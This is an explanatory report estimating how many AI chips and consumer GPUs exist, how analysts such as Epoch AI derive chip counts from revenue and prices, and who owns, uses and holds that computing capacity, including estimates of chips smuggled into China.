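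The share with at least 8 GB is more stable, at 72% in October and 75% in November. A year earlier it was about 61%, not counting 24 GB cards, but part of the rise must come from Valve's change to the software. It seems reasonable to say that 60–75% of discrete GPUs, or 180 to 225 million, can hold a model of about 12 billion parameters. Such a model can summarise a document or draft an email, though it is far weaker than the models behind the leading chatbots.

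Perhaps only 10–20% of discrete GPUs, or 30 to 60 million, have the 16 GB of memory needed for a model with 24 billion parameters. No ordinary gaming card can hold a model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, because that takes 35 GB and the card with the most memory, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB.

Memory sizes have risen with each generation of cards, but Peddie warns that shortages could interrupt this. Makers may keep the same amount of memory for longer or charge more for it.

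### Game consoles

Console makers publish sales figures, except for Microsoft, which stopped reporting Xbox unit sales in 2015. In 2022 it told Brazil's competition authority that Sony had sold more than twice as many consoles in the previous generation, which implies Xbox One sales below 59 million. Outside analysts estimate that Microsoft has sold around 30 million of the newer Xbox Series X and S.

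The other figures below are the companies' own totals through the end of 2025, except for the PlayStation 4 figure, which Sony last updated in 2022. The last column assumes nearly all newest-generation consoles are still in use, along with half to two thirds of Switches, a third to a half of PlayStation 4s and a quarter to a half of Xbox Ones.

| Console | Launched | Sold (millions) | In use (millions) |
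|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 | 2020 | 92 | 85–92 |
| Xbox Series X and S | 2020 | about 30 | 28–30 |
| Switch 2 | 2025 | 17 | 17 |
| Switch | 2017 | 155 | 80–105 |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | 117 | 40–60 |
| Xbox One | 2013 | under 59 | 15–30 |

These add up to between 265 and 334 million consoles. The Switch and the PlayStation 4 account for most of the uncertainty, because they sold the most and are old enough that many owners may have put them away.

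## How are sales of data-centre AI chips estimated?

Chip makers rarely say how many AI chips they sell, but listed companies must report their revenue. Most estimates therefore divide revenue by the price of a chip. Analysts must first estimate both figures, because the reported revenue covers several products and big customers negotiate their prices in private. Epoch AI uses this approach for NVIDIA, Google and AMD. For Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, it relies on company statements, sightings of data centres and other analysts' counts.

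### From NVIDIA's revenue to a number of chips

NVIDIA reports its data-centre revenue every quarter, split into compute and networking. Compute is mostly GPUs and the servers around them, while networking is the cables and switches that connect them. Epoch AI uses only the compute figure. NVIDIA's financial year ends in late January, so the periods below don't match calendar years.

| Period | Compute revenue |
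|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | $11.3 billion |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $38.9 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $102.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $111.0 billion |

Software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion of this revenue in 2024, out of roughly $100 billion. Epoch AI assumes that hardware brings in 95–99% of the total.

Epoch AI then divides the revenue among NVIDIA's chip generations, mainly Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and its successor Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. NVIDIA publishes no regular breakdown, but its managers often mention figures when they discuss results with investors. They said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. Where they gave no figure, Epoch AI estimates one from related evidence. For example,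 it uses China's share of revenue to estimate sales of the H20, NVIDIA's Hopper chip for the Chinese market.

Prices are the hardest part to estimate, since NVIDIA publishes no price list for its AI chips. Epoch AI estimates a price range for each chip from press reports and analysts' estimates.

| Chip | Assumed price | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports of about $10,000, plus an allowance for servers |
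| H100 and H200, sold in 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | Analysts' estimates from a time of shortage |
| H100 and H200, sold in 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | Reports of $20,000–25,000 by late 2024, adjusted upwards |
| H100 and H200, sold in 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | Estimates of server costs, adjusted upwards |
| H20 | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | Prices of complete racks, less networking |
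| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | The B200's price plus 10–20% |

Published prices often disagree because some are for a chip alone and others are for a complete server, divided by the number of chips in it. In May 2023 SemiAnalysis estimated that the eight H100s in a server cost about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per chip. NVIDIA earns much more per chip when it sells the complete server, but Dell, Supermicro and other companies build most of the servers. One 2023 estimate implies that parts other than GPUs made up less than 10% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for this.

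Blackwell chips usually come in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B200 rack costs $3.2–3.5 million ($44,000–49,000 per chip), while HSBC estimates $2.6 million ($36,000 per chip). Some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to other companies that build racks. After allowing for both, Epoch AI estimated $35,000–40,000 per chip, then widened the range, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

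For example, NVIDIA's revenue from Blackwell was $11 billion in the quarter to 26 January 2025. Subtracting 3% for software and services leaves $10.7 billion, and dividing that by $37,200, the middle of the B200's price range, gives 287,000 chips. Of the quarter's 91 days, 65 were in 2024, so about 205,000 of the chips count towards the last calendar quarter of that year (own arithmetic). In its quarterly data from January 2026, Epoch AI estimates 201,000, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000.

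The models produce that interval by treating each uncertain input as a range. They repeat the calculation many times with a different price from the range each time, and the spread of the results becomes the interval. In this example, the two ends of the price range alone would give 181,000 and 231,000 chips, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the price.

Across all chip makers, most of Epoch AI's intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. NVIDIA's are narrower, at around 15% either way. Adding up many quarters doesn't cancel the errors, because the same price assumption affects every quarter. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the count will be about 9% too low each quarter.

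### The Hopper check

In late 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed sales figures that can be used to check the estimates. He said that NVIDIA had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion by October 2025, excluding China, which is an average of $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI, however, divides NVIDIA's compute revenue by chip generation and attributes about $126 billion to Hopper.

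The table shows how many chips each average price implies for the two revenue figures (own arithmetic).

| Average price | Chips, if revenue was $100 billion | Chips, if revenue was $126 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.0 million | 6.3 million |
| $25,000 | 4.0 million | 5.0 million |
| $30,000 | 3.3 million | 4.2 million |
| $35,000 | 2.9 million | 3.6 million |

At $25,000 per chip, revenue of $126 billion would mean NVIDIA sold about 5 million chips, and Huang probably wouldn't have rounded 5 million down to 4 million. A price of about $30,000 fits his count much better. Epoch AI's model gives an estimate of 4.3 million chips, which implies an average price of about $29,300 (own arithmetic).

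The $26 billion difference in revenue probably has several causes. Both of Huang's numbers are round, so the true revenue could be well above $100 billion. NVIDIA also earned some money from server parts and software. The L40 may also contribute, because Epoch AI counts its sales as zero and so includes its revenue in the Hopper total. But one analyst forecast L40 sales of only $2–3 billion in 2023, far too little to explain the difference.

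The H200 may also have raised the average price. It has 141 GB of memory compared with the H100's 80 GB, which adds about $1,000 to the cost of making it. If NVIDIA kept its usual gross margin of 75%, so that production costs were a quarter of the price, the extra memory would add about $4,000 to the price.

The model's estimate of 4.3 million chips is close to Huang's figure of 4 million partly because Epoch AI used his figure in setting its prices. Reports from late 2024 put the H100 at $20,000–25,000, but Epoch AI assumed $25,000–32,000 for that year, citing both possible server revenue and Huang's count. At $25,000 throughout, the same method would have given 5 million chips, 25% more than he disclosed. Epoch AI also fixed a bug that had lowered the chip count by making its NVIDIA model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended.

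### Blackwell and the two-die trap

Huang also said that NVIDIA had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, again excluding China. He counted each processor die, a single piece of silicon, as a GPU. An H100 has one processor die, while a Blackwell chip has two, joined in one package. According to small print on his slide, Blackwell and Rubin, the generation after it, have two GPUs per chip. By the usual count, which treats each package as one GPU, NVIDIA had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips.

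Blackwell had sold 25% fewer chips than Hopper, but treating the 6 million as a count of chips would suggest it had sold 50% more. The mistake would also double the estimate of computing capacity. At 2.5 H100e each, 3 million chips come to 7.5 million H100e, not 15 million.

Epoch AI's model estimates that 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s had been sold by October 2025. The total of 2.54 million is 15% below the disclosed 3 million. Rounding doesn't explain the difference. Each chip has two dies, so 2.54 million chips have about 5 million dies, while 3 million chips have 6 million.

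Epoch AI's Hopper count is slightly high and its Blackwell count is low, so it suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. This could explain part of the difference but not all of it. The missing 460,000 chips would be worth about $18 billion at Epoch AI's prices, roughly as much as its model assigns to all Hopper sales outside China in 2025 (own arithmetic). But NVIDIA was still selling Hopper chips that year, and their sales rose in one quarter.

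A lower price seems more likely. If NVIDIA earned the $100 billion from Blackwell that the model implies and sold 3 million chips, the average price would be about $33,000 (own arithmetic). That is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200, but within HSBC's estimate of $30,000–35,000 per chip for B200s sold in pairs with a main processor. Epoch AI also notes that its prices are for chips in racks, and that NVIDIA sells some cheaper versions.

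The two errors nearly cancel out in the number of chips. The model's total for both generations is 6.8 million, compared with the 7 million that Huang disclosed. They don't cancel out in capacity, because a Blackwell chip is much more powerful than one from the earlier generation, and Huang's counts imply about 8% more H100e than the model does (own arithmetic).

### Google, Amazon and the smaller makers

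For other companies the evidence is thinner, and each one needs a method of its own.

| Maker | Starting point | How Epoch AI gets to chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broadcom's AI revenue | Google's part, divided by an estimated price | Broadcom doesn't publish its revenue by customer |
| Amazon | Amazon's own figure for one chip | Uses the figure directly | Little evidence on older and newer chips |
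| AMD | Data-centre revenue | The AI part, divided by price | AMD rarely publishes the AI part |
| Huawei | Analysts' counts | Chooses among them | The counts differ up to fourfold |
| Cambricon | Chips sold, from its annual report | Subtracts chips not meant for data centres | Uncertain speed of the chip |

**Google.** Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which arranges their production. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2024 financial year, and its managers said custom AI chips made up 65–70% of this. Its other big customer for such chips was Meta, which spent just under $1 billion with Broadcom and had to disclose this because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves about $7–7.5 billion for Google. The same method gives roughly $12 billion for 2025.

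To estimate the price of a TPU, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make, so a 60% margin gives a price of about $12,500. Epoch AI's central estimate is $12,000. Other analysts' figures range from $8,000 to $13,000.

The mix of models affects the number of chips more than their total computing capacity. If Google had spent its $12 billion in 2025 only on the TPU v6e, at about $4,100 each, it would have received 2.9 million chips, compared with 1 million if it had bought only TPUv7s. The computing capacity would have been much closer, at 2.7 million H100e for the v6e and 2.3 million for the TPUv7 (own arithmetic).

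Assigning Broadcom's revenue to customers has become harder in 2026, because analysts can no longer simply subtract the revenue from one small customer. Broadcom's AI chip revenue rose to $16.7 billion in one quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* lists growing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta.

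**Amazon.** Epoch AI's worst known error is its first estimate for Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip. In January 2026 You and colleagues estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of them, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. They had used satellite images and company statements to estimate that two data centres, in Indiana and Mississippi, held 1.3 million chips for Anthropic, and assumed these were about half of the total. On 5 February Amazon said it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, so the estimate was 1.8 times the true number, which was below the plausible range.

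Epoch AI had overestimated the number of chips at the two sites and underestimated their share of the total. It now estimates that the sites hold about 1 million chips, almost three quarters of Amazon's total (own arithmetic). Even with the newer numbers, the data-centre method gives a central estimate of 1.9 million. Sightings of data centres are useful for setting a minimum, but they can't show how many chips are elsewhere.

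Amazon said that the chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running, so Epoch AI allows for an error of about 10%. Epoch AI had no estimate for the newer Trainium3 when it revised its method in February. For Amazon's older chips, its estimate for 2024 ranges from 200,000 to 1 million. Each of these is only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2, so even 1 million would have provided about a fifth of the capacity of Amazon's own chips.

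AMD's data-centre revenue includes ordinary server processors as well as its Instinct AI chips. The company said Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but Instinct's 2025 revenue is less clear. Epoch AI assumed that Instinct made up 25–40% of AMD's $3.24 billion of data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2025, or $0.8–1.3 billion. The top of that range is 1.6 times the bottom, before accounting for uncertainty about prices.

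**Huawei.** Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on other analysts, who gave these figures for the Ascend 910B and the more powerful 910C in 2025.

| Analyst | 910B | 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |

Epoch AI uses figures of 200,000 for Huawei's 910B chip and 600,000 for its 910C, mainly following SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei had also been importing parts. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein differ by 15% in the number of chips, but with Epoch AI's conversion factors, SemiAnalysis's figures give 43% more computing capacity than Bernstein's because they include many more of the faster 910C (own arithmetic).

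Cambricon's annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves 110,000. It estimates that Cambricon sold about 25,000 in 2024. A separate report supports this estimate, because ByteDance reportedly bought 20,000 Cambricon chips in 2024, which would be 80% of the total, and Cambricon's largest customer accounted for 79% of its revenue. The speed of the chip is much less certain than the number sold. Epoch AI uses a press figure that makes each chip equivalent to 0.26 H100e.

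Epoch AI says it is most confident in its estimates for NVIDIA and least confident in those for Amazon. Since Amazon's disclosure, however, the Huawei estimate looks less reliable than Amazon's, at least for 2025. It depends on a choice between analysts whose figures differ fourfold, and Epoch AI warns against taking its error ranges for Huawei too literally.

### How far rival estimates differ

SemiAnalysis sells its own model of AI chip sales to clients, so outsiders can compare only the parts that it or the press has published. The table compares Epoch AI's figures for a few quantities with the lowest and highest that other analysts have published.

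| Quantity | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a TPUv7 | $8,000 | $13,000 | 1.6 | $12,000 |
| Huawei 910B chips, 2024 | 200,000 | 450,000 | 2.3 | 400,000 |
| Amazon's own AI chips, 2024 | 500,000 | 1.3 million | 2.6 | 0.5–1.3 million |
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 200,000 | 805,000 | 4.0 | 800,000 |

The high estimate for Amazon comes from Omdia, which doesn't break it down by chip type. The low estimate combines SemiAnalysis' relative production figures with Amazon's later disclosure.

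Estimates for NVIDIA agree much better. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that NVIDIA shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, and Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to 963,000. But the two estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI based its H20 price partly on the same Reuters report. Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis' figures in its estimates for Huawei and Amazon and in its Blackwell prices, so agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis often isn't independent confirmation.

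### Sold, installed and still running

A chip counts as sold when its maker records the revenue, usually on delivery. The buyer may be a server builder, who still has to assemble the machine and ship it to a data centre for installation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that these steps take between half a quarter and two quarters, but detailed evidence is scarce. One of the few public figures is from CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs. It once took about three months after delivery to start earning money from a chip, but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Delays can also be much longer. In early 2025, heating problems reportedly left many racks of B200s idle for months.

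When sales are growing fast, even a short delay between sale and installation makes a big difference to how many chips are running. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. Epoch AI estimates that 74% of the capacity Meta owned at the end of 2025 was running (90% interval 62–91%).

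These estimates assume the same delay between sale and operation for every chip. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of how this can go wrong, in which two thirds of chips start operating after a year and the rest start immediately. If cumulative sales have tripled over the year, assuming a one-year delay for every chip would put 33% of all chips sold in operation. The true share would be 56%, because a third of the chips sold during the year would already be running (own arithmetic).

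Long installation delays should eventually reduce sales, since customers won't keep buying chips they can't install. Sales figures also leave out chips that NVIDIA and AMD have made but not yet recorded as revenue, and Epoch AI adjusts for these when it estimates how many components chip makers use.

Epoch AI's totals include chips that have failed or been retired, and it acknowledges that the lifetime of AI hardware is disputed. Lifetimes are hard to estimate partly because a working chip may not be worth running once a newer one can do the same work with much less electricity.

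Cloud companies seem to expect AI chips to last for years, since SemiAnalysis describes five-year rental contracts as typical. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent part of a newer site and all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre whose 200,000 Hopper chips had started work between September 2024 and early 2025. The deal shows that Hopper chips were still valuable after more than a year of use, but not whether they will last six years.

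The dispute over chip lifetimes hardly affects the total for 2025, because so few of the chips were old. The table shows how much would have gone out of use by the end of 2025 under different lifetimes. We calculated this from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, using totals of roughly 20 million chips and 20 million H100e.

| If every chip lasts | Chips out of use | Share of all chips | Share of all capacity |
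|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 3.2 million | 16% | 8% |
| Three years | 0.9 million | 4% | 1.4% |
| Four years or more | almost none | 0% | 0% |

The figures start in 2022 and leave out some smaller makers before 2024, so the true shares would be slightly higher. Retiring old chips affects the chip count more than the computing capacity because old chips are less powerful.

Failures would have a small effect for the same reason. If the total triples every year, the average chip is only about 11 months old, so a hypothetical failure rate of 5% a year would have removed less than 5% of the chips (own arithmetic).

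### Chips outside the count

Epoch AI leaves out several families of AI chips, which it thinks together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. It bases this estimate on limited research into each company, on supplies of memory and packaging, and on the argument that it would have heard of any other maker as large as AMD.

Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. Most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has published little about its own chip, Maia. Both companies make far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI.

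Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, so it probably sold fewer. Even 250,000 would have been only about 1% of the total (own arithmetic). Before NVIDIA took over most of its business, the start-up Groq told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025. Cerebras, another start-up, has a large contract with OpenAI but has published little about its shipments.

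The untracked share could grow. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping the first chip designed by OpenAI, which Epoch AI's published method doesn't yet cover. This could also inflate the Google estimate, because any OpenAI revenue that analysts fail to subtract from Broadcom's total would be counted as extra TPUs.

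## How many AI chips exist, and who holds them?

Companies had sold roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The capacity sold will probably reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, but that figure is an extrapolation. Five American companies own about 70% of the capacity, and Chinese companies own between 5% and 13%, depending on how many chips smugglers have brought in.

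### The latest total

The 2025 totals for chips and H100e match by coincidence. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 11 million chips and 6.6 million H100e at the end of 2024, so the average chip then had 0.6 times the capacity of an H100. The roughly 9 million chips sold in 2025 averaged about 1.5 H100e, mainly because NVIDIA switched to Blackwell. This raised the average for all chips to about 1 H100e (own arithmetic).

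An older estimate of the world's capacity, more than 15 million H100e, still circulates. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) and is lower mainly because the data for most makers stopped in autumn 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* also records two later revisions that almost cancel out. Epoch AI raised the estimated capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, after experts advised that Google moves to new TPU models faster than it had assumed. That added about 0.8 million H100e, while the cut to Amazon's Trainium2 removed about 0.7 million (own arithmetic).

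Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, still gives totals for late 2025, so a figure for the end of 2026 has to be calculated. Companies had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December, so they sold about 4 million in the last quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The table continues that trend (own arithmetic, in millions of H100e).

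| Quarter | Sold in the quarter | Total sold by its end |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 4.0 | 20 |
| January–March 2026 | 5.0 | 25 |
| April–June 2026 | 6.3 | 31 |
| July–September 2026 | 8.0 | 39 |
| October–December 2026 | 10.0 | 49 |

The starting point is the weakest part of this projection, because 16 million and 20 million are both round numbers. If sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 3 million H100e, the total at the end of 2026 would be 42 million, and if they were 5 million, it would be 57 million.

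The growth rate is easier to check. NVIDIA's revenue doubled in the year to its latest quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which implies that the capacity NVIDIA sells grew about 2.6-fold. Google shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.5 times the 0.8 million in Epoch AI's data for the same quarter of 2025.

The number of chips has grown more slowly than their total computing capacity, because newer chips are more powerful. Google's TPUs averaged 2.5 H100e in the third quarter of 2026. If the average for all makers in 2026 is between 2 and 2.5, the year's 29 million H100e will come from 12 to 15 million chips, bringing the total to 32 to 35 million chips (own arithmetic).

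These totals cover chips sold. Assuming chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and about 39 million would be running at the end of 2026.

### Chips by designer

For each designer in the table, we added up the figures in the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data. For Amazon, we combined the company's own later count of Trainium2 chips with Epoch AI's range for the older models.

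| Designer | Chips (millions) | Capacity (million H100e) | H100e per chip | Data run to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 9.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | October 2025 |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 | early November 2025 |
| Amazon | 1.6–2.4 | 1.0–1.1 | 0.5–0.6 | end of 2025 |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.6 | end of 2025 |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | September 2025 |

NVIDIA has about half of the chips and two thirds of the capacity, while Google has about 30% of the chips and 18% of the capacity. Both had sold more by the end of the year, when NVIDIA's total was over 13 million H100e, Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million by then.

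AMD comes last by number of chips but has about the same capacity as Amazon, which has two to three times as many chips. Nearly all of AMD's chips are large and match or exceed an H100 on paper, while Amazon and Google have bought many small, cheap chips. About 2.4 million of Google's TPUs are v5e models, which have 0.2 H100e each and make up 42% of Google's chips but 15% of its capacity.

NVIDIA's chips also vary widely in capacity. The H20, a weakened chip for China, accounts for 16% of the NVIDIA chips in the table but only 2% of their capacity, while Blackwell accounts for 27% of the chips and 56% of the capacity.

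### Owners

Most AI chips belong to hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The table divides the 20 million H100e among their owners. The figures for Google and Meta come from Epoch AI, and I calculated the others from its percentages.

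| Owner | Capacity (million H100e) |
|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 |
| Meta | 2.3 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 6.9 |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 |
| All others | 4.7 |

Microsoft has about half of the 6.9 million. The last row includes smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, and the AI company xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

Google leads because of its TPUs. Without them it would have about 1 million H100e, less than Meta has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that the other hyperscalers get most of their capacity from NVIDIA.

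None of these companies publishes a list of its chips, so Epoch AI has to estimate their purchases. NVIDIA has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts' estimates through 2024 average about 21% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

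Epoch AI then compared these shares with each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, NVIDIA chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024. That is implausible for a company that was building more and more for AI, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

The combined share of the five companies is more reliable than the figure for any one of them, because NVIDIA's own statements limit how far the combined share can be wrong, whereas the split between companies relies on analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024.

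Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. This worked until the end of 2025, but Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs directly to Anthropic in 2026, and Epoch AI will need to credit those chips to a different owner. The hyperscalers' share may also have stopped rising. NVIDIA said that in the quarter to January 2026, customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth, and the top five hyperscalers brought in slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue.

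### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and smaller cloud companies. Google owns far more chips than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses, because it also rents chips to customers and runs its other products on them.

In May 2026, Epoch AI roughly estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) together had less than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave an estimate for each of five developers.

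| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI total 3.5 million H100e, which agrees with the May estimate. All five companies total 6.1 million (own arithmetic). That is 38% of the capacity in operation if chips take one quarter to install, but 51% if they take two. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five used less than half of the world's AI capacity therefore depends on how quickly data centres get chips running. But a longer delay would also lower the OpenAI estimate, because fewer of its chips would be Blackwells.

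The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. An H100 or H200 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A B200 needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the computing capacity. At those rates, 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.3 million H100e if OpenAI used only H100s and H200s, or 2.3 million if it used only B200s (own arithmetic). Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips followed NVIDIA's sales, which gives 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million.

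Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic starts from a capacity figure of 1.4 gigawatts in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had an interest in how the comparison with its rival looked. Anthropic also reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, although it had 74% as much power by the memo's figures. This could be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or because it pays less for Amazon's and Google's chips. The two Amazon data centres that probably serve Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and Anthropic rents many other chips, so a total of about 1 million H100e is plausible.

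The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are wide because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, but that half includes some customers' use of Google's own Gemini models. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and adverts people see.

Epoch AI's totals for OpenAI and Anthropic don't cover quite the same chips. The OpenAI total leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add up to 25%. The Anthropic total includes the equivalent chips, because Anthropic pays for them.

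The ranking has probably changed since December 2025. Anthropic's deal to rent Colossus 1 moves about 300,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. On the December figures, that alone would raise Anthropic's total to about 1.5 million H100e and halve SpaceXAI's.

### Location

American cloud companies have data centres in many countries, so a chip owner's nationality doesn't show where its chips are. Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. It is a coincidence that the American share is almost the same as the five hyperscalers' 71%.

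Customs records help estimate where AI chips end up, because TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan. Almost every chip in another country must have crossed a border, and customs offices record the value of what crosses by product type and trading partner. A country's imports minus its re-exports are roughly what it kept. Epoch AI adds China's own production separately because it doesn't cross a border.

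Errors in re-export records can greatly distort estimates of how much AI hardware a country keeps. Suppose a country imports $10 billion worth of AI servers and re-exports $7 billion worth, but records only $4 billion of those re-exports. It would seem to have kept $6 billion worth, twice the true amount.

Customs records also give the value of a shipment, which analysts have to convert into computing capacity using an estimated price. Ordinary servers can fall into the same product category as AI servers. The records can show where a chip is but not who uses it, so chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre count towards Malaysia.

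### China and smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025, less than the 10% share in the import data, and that their share had been falling. The sales data give a similar figure. Huawei's chips come to 0.7 million H100e and the NVIDIA models made for China to 0.4 million, a total of 1.1 million, or about 5.4% of 20 million (own arithmetic). Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as China's main supplier because US export rules tightened in April 2025 and NVIDIA stopped selling the H20 there.

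The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and buyers have got around the rules by ordering through other countries. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be roughly a third of China's AI capacity.

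NVIDIA earned revenue from these chips, so the world total already includes them. Counting them as Chinese moves them from other owners' shares to China's (own arithmetic).

| Smuggled capacity | China's total | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million H100e | 5% |
| 290,000 H100e | 1.4 million | 7% |
| 660,000 H100e | 1.7 million | 9% |
| 1.6 million H100e | 2.7 million | 13% |

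The median brings the ownership figure close to the 10% in the import data. Smuggled chips may well partly explain why the import figure is higher. Smuggling them breaks American law but not Chinese law, so the importer may have no reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

Trade records between Malaysia and China are consistent with smuggling, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Exporters evading export controls would have had a reason to declare a different destination, but trade statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

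At the complete-server price of $34,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 94,000 H100s. If the servers held B200s at $44,000–49,000 per chip, the same money would buy 65,000 to 73,000, or up to about 180,000 H100e (own arithmetic). Smugglers probably charge more than the normal price, which would lower both figures. Malaysia could therefore account for at most about a quarter of the median estimate.

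The think tank CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk have published somewhat lower estimates of smuggling than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI notes that its median is within their ranges and that their medians are within its own. Its estimate covers only chips that physically entered China. Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad without breaking US rules, and neither the smuggling estimate nor the ownership figures include these rented chips.

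Independent evidence on China's data centres is scarce. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data in its charts of large AI computing clusters as a lower bound, because the data cover only verified systems and China publishes little.

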